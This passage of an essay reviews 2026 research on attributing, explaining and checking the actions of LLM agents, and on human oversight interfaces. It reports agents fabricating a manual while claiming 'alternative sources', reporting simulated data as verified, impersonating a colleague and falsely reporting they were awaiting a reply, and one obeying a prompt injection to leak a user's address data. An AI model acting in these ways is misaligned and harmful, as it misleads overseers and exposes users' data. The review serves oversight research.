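The sentence's score is its drop plus its hold. Suppose the memory contains the sentences "Customers gave refunds high ratings" and "This customer prefers email". Removing the sentence about ratings lowers the probability of a refund from 0.40 to 0.02, and keeping only that sentence gives a probability of 0.05. Its drop is 3.00 and its hold is −2.08, for a total of 0.92. Removing the sentence about email lowers the probability only to 0.38, and keeping only that sentence gives a probability of 0.0005. Its drop is 0.05 and its hold is −6.68, for a total of −6.63. Hold is usually negative because one sentence rarely supports an action as well as the whole history does, but the scores are used only to rank the sentences.

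Combining the tests helps with redundant inputs, such as the two reasons for the car to brake. If two sentences each give sufficient reason for the action, both do well on the hold test, so they still rank above an irrelevant sentence.

The gains for whole items are less robust because they depend on the order of the history. Suppose the memory had come before the customer's question and had raised the probability only from 0.001 to 0.002, because the agent did not yet have a customer to refund. The question would then have raised it to 0.40. The memory's gain would be 0.69 and the question's 5.30, even though the agent would have ended up with the same information. An early item that matters only in combination with a later one can therefore look unimportant.

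Probabilities avoid one problem with Q-values. Like SARFA's shares, the probabilities of all possible next texts add up to 1, so an item can make one action more probable only by making others less probable. But the method scores the exact words of the action, so an item may get a high score for supplying a phrase, such as the name of a product, without affecting the decision to buy it. Qian and colleagues suggest measuring similarity in meaning instead, but they didn't test this.

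### The frugal adviser and the $1,000 chair

The researchers built seven test cases and took an eighth from an existing benchmark. The agent in all eight was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. In one case, the agent was a family's financial adviser, told to be extremely frugal. It had advised the user to look for a cheaper alternative to an expensive gaming laptop. The user bought the laptop anyway and reported a month later that the purchase had saved money and brought in extra income. When the user then asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended buying it.

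The user's report about the laptop had the highest score of anything in the history. In its highest-scoring sentence, the user said that the laptop's performance had helped them earn $800. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent generalised too broadly from one success, which seems right, because a chair doesn't help anyone earn money the way a fast computer might.

An engineer could learn from this that user reports can override the agent's instructions, but predicting what the agent will do next is harder. It may now endorse any expensive purchase, or only things the user could call tools for work, or it may become frugal again after one report of a bad purchase. The scores for the chair are compatible with all three possibilities, just as one saliency map of the pellet was compatible with two different Pac-Man agents. The researchers could have tested these possibilities by changing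 the report or the item for sale and running the agent again.

Attribution was more conclusive in a case where the agent made a false claim about its own work. A user asked for a training manual based on a particular report and described the report's main findings. The agent's searches failed, but it said it had found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual. Attribution gave the highest scores to the user's description rather than to any search result, which is good evidence that the agent made up the manual from the request.

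In another case, the agent opened an email containing a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The agent then sent the user's private address data to an outsider. The method correctly picked out the email and the sentence that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

To evaluate the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only removes sentences. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 correct out of 16, a difference of only two. Because the test measures agreement with human expectations, a faithful method would score badly if an agent relied on something that no person would think to mark, as the Sonic agents relied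 on the timer.

### Different questions about the same action

One action can contain several decisions, each with its own source. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a reservation. An auditor needs the relevant policy to see why the agent was allowed to cancel, and the customer's original message to see where it got the reservation number. The auditor can't answer both questions from a single ranking of the history by influence.

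In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. They collected 1,396 questions about simulated runs, mostly of customer-service agents. The questions ask which policy an action was based on, where a value such as a postcode came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what caused unsafe behaviour. Each question has one correct source, and a typical history has about 23 steps before the action. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people reviewed them. In 17.6% of cases, at least one reviewer thought another source was also plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on one.

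The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first when three small language models computed the scores. PrefixDelta is Qian's revealing method under another name. The removal method adapts the drop score from sentences to whole items. ContextCite removes random sets of items and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
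|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing items in order (PrefixDelta) | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Removing one item | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| ContextCite | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Liu's scoring method | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% |

The comparison disadvantages the three older methods. They had no access to the auditor's question, so they could not give different answers to different questions about the same action. They also used small stand-in models, whereas Qian's group computed the scores with the model that had acted. Some of the revealing method's failures also look systematic. With Granite, it almost never ranked the source first but ranked it in the top three 42% of the time, so some other item must have repeatedly ranked first.

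Liu's method gives a small model the history and a choice between the recorded action and an alternative without the detail in question. For a question about a postcode, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that postcode. The method then computes the gradient of the model's preference for each word in the history, and gives more weight to words that resemble the question:

w = a × exp(R / τ)

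Here a is the size of the gradient, R is the word's similarity to the question and τ controls how much the similarity counts. With τ at 0.1, a word with a similarity of 0.3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a word with an equally large gradient and a similarity of 0.1. The method adds up the weights in each step and divides the sum by the square root of the number of words, so that long steps don't score higher just because they are long.

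The full system combines three small models. If all three rank the same step first, the system chooses that step. Otherwise, a slightly larger model picks from their top candidates. On 1,041 questions that the researchers had not used for tuning, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. The best of the larger commercial models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4% when given the question and the history directly. The averages hide big differences between types of question:

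| Question about | Liu's system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| The policy behind an action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| An earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| The origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |

When Liu's system got the origin of a value wrong, it usually chose a step where the agent had reused the value. In one run, a customer asked the agent to find a new address in past orders. The postcode first appeared in an order that the agent looked up at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent copied the postcode into another order. An auditor who trusted this answer would miss the order that the postcode came from.

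Liu and colleagues trace the basis of an action in the visible record, which they distinguish from identifying what caused the model to act. In their study, some stand-in models matched the reviewers' answers better than the model that had taken the actions. That makes sense if the task is mainly to read the record and work out where things came from, but a high score is then little evidence of faithfulness.

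Qian's group and Liu's compared these attributions with human judgements of the right answer, which could matter a great deal for accountability after an incident. Neither group tested whether the attributions help anyone predict what an agent will do.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Attribution scores identify what influenced an action, so they are a poor guide to evidence that should have influenced it but didn't. Agents' failures often seem to involve such evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), the history contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged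 it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The paper also describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a file. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An attribution explanation of the last few turns would probably highlight the agent's earlier statements that it had asked Alex. The observations that showed the mistake would have low scores because the agent had not used them. Saliency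 maps had the same problem with missed animals in photographs.

The 72% figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers did not check its agreement with human annotators. It was looking for faults in runs identified to it as failures, and hindsight can make contradicting evidence easier to find. There was also no comparison group of successful runs, so it's unclear how often agents ignore contradictory evidence and still succeed. Despite the paper's title, 59 of the runs were short, with a median of about nine steps. Among the 29 runs from a longer-running system, with a median of 33 steps, 90% had contradicting evidence.

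Explanations can be designed to show such gaps. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) divide the user's goal into requirements. At each step, a program records whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether the history contains evidence that it has. The program uses the label "missed external evidence" when a search result meets a requirement but the agent doesn't act on it, and "ungrounded" when the agent treats a requirement as met without any support. There is no separate label for contradictory evidence, so a belief that the history contradicts would presumably get the same label as one that the history doesn't mention.

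To check these reports, human annotators filled in the same structure for 32 runs. On average, the reports matched the annotators' versions 90% of the time for one type of agent and 64% of the time for another. A language model that filled in the structure in one go matched only 7.5% of the time for the first type. People also rated summaries based on the reports as more faithful and complete than summaries a language model wrote directly from the history. But these ratings don't test what the explanations help people do.

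### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch, edit its plan or take over. The system shows users a trace, which is a record of every action with explanations and screenshots.

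In the initial study, people gave the agent tasks and watched or checked its work as they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

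The researchers then tried three shorter displays with finished results: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so the ranking is tentative. People's comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. People can make this mistake more easily with a flowchart, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

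For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the results were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages are enough to work out where those two answers came from:

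| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right results accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, and those who missed errors were more confident. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. The paper reports this as finding errors faster, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

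The display may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and followed the agent's own account of its work, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. A real system that relied on the agent's account would have the same weakness.

### Evidence that people can click

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is designed to make checking easier by letting people use the web pages that an agent used. The researchers first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about 25% of the steps contained evidence for the final answer. Most of the rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages with evidence. It reopens these pages live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

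Suppose someone asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location on the page, change it and get the right list, because the student filter and the price order are already set. A user who had only a screenshot would have to start the search again.

Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer if they found a mistake. They used HANSEL for four answers, and for the other four they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. They could see the full list of the agent's actions in both conditions. When people got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it (p < .001). They also found the task less effortful with HANSEL. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0%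 without it, but this difference was not significant (p = .29). When the agent was wrong, they were right 67.9% of the time with HANSEL (19 of 28 answers) and 60.7% without it (17 of 28).

This is better evidence of faster checking than the Magentic-UI study provides, and it fits the idea that an explanation is useful when it makes checking easier. But people's confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a large increase given that they got only four more answers right out of 56. Some participants used the evidence pages to start their own investigation. Others looked only at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without checking that it had done them properly.

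HANSEL highlights what another model considers relevant to the answer. The result looks like a saliency map, but nobody tested whether the highlighted parts influenced the agent. That may not matter much for checking an answer. A bigger concern is that HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But an empty display can be useful. When an agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from background knowledge, HANSEL had no evidence page to show, which would warn a user to check the answer.

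Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a display for people who supervise several agents at once. It separates an agent's reasoning, tool use and files, and shows how long each part of the work took. Eight people answered questions about two finished research runs, one with AgentGUI and the other with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = .023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = .031), though one person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of this difference.

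The quiz covered facts such as what the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, and it indicated where to look. So the experiment is good evidence that layout affects how quickly people find information in a long record. Participants didn't have to judge whether the agent's work was sound, which people struggled to do in the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies.

### Anticipating the next action

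All the measured comparisons between these interfaces used finished runs. Checking afterwards works well for an apartment search, because the user can discard a wrong answer. It is too late when the agent has already emailed private data to an attacker. To prevent that, someone would have to anticipate the action, or the system would have to ask for approval first, as Magentic-UI does before steps it can't undo.

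A search of research preprints found no experiment in which people predict a language-model agent's next action, with or without an explanation. In studies such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people predicted a language model's individual answers and did not have to follow a series of actions and tool outputs.

The closest evidence is *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), which describes people using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. They generally couldn't tell what a request would lead to, and they formed their mental models from the results instead of from anything the agents showed them beforehand. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they asked only for the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and the users felt stuck.

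People may also expect models to behave better than they do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. Their predictions of its empathy correlated well (0.68) with a measurement taken inside the model, but overall they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. Predicting a chatbot's traits is different from predicting an agent's actions, though an equally optimistic operator would probably intervene too late.

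A prediction test for these agents could use the financial adviser. Participants would read its history, including the report about the laptop, and predict whether it would endorse the chair. Some would also see an attribution explanation of an earlier recommendation. Everyone would then predict what the agent would say if the laptop had broken after a week, or if the user wanted a $1,000 handbag. Because language models can respond differently each time, researchers would need to run the agent repeatedly and compare people's predictions with how often it took each action. People could predict consequential choices, such as whether the agent will spend money, share data or ask for permission, but there would be no point in asking them to predict the exact wording of its next step.

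For now, an agent's plan is the most direct help people get in anticipating what it will do. Magentic-UI shows its plan before it starts and lets the user edit it. But people could not have learned from the plan for the aquarium task that the agent would estimate a ticket price after failing to find one, because it decided to do so only when its search failed. Participants in Fernandes and Sardinha's shared-kitchen experiment had a related complaint about a simpler agent's announcements. They wanted to know what the agent would do after its current subtask and whether it would stick to its role for more than a few seconds.
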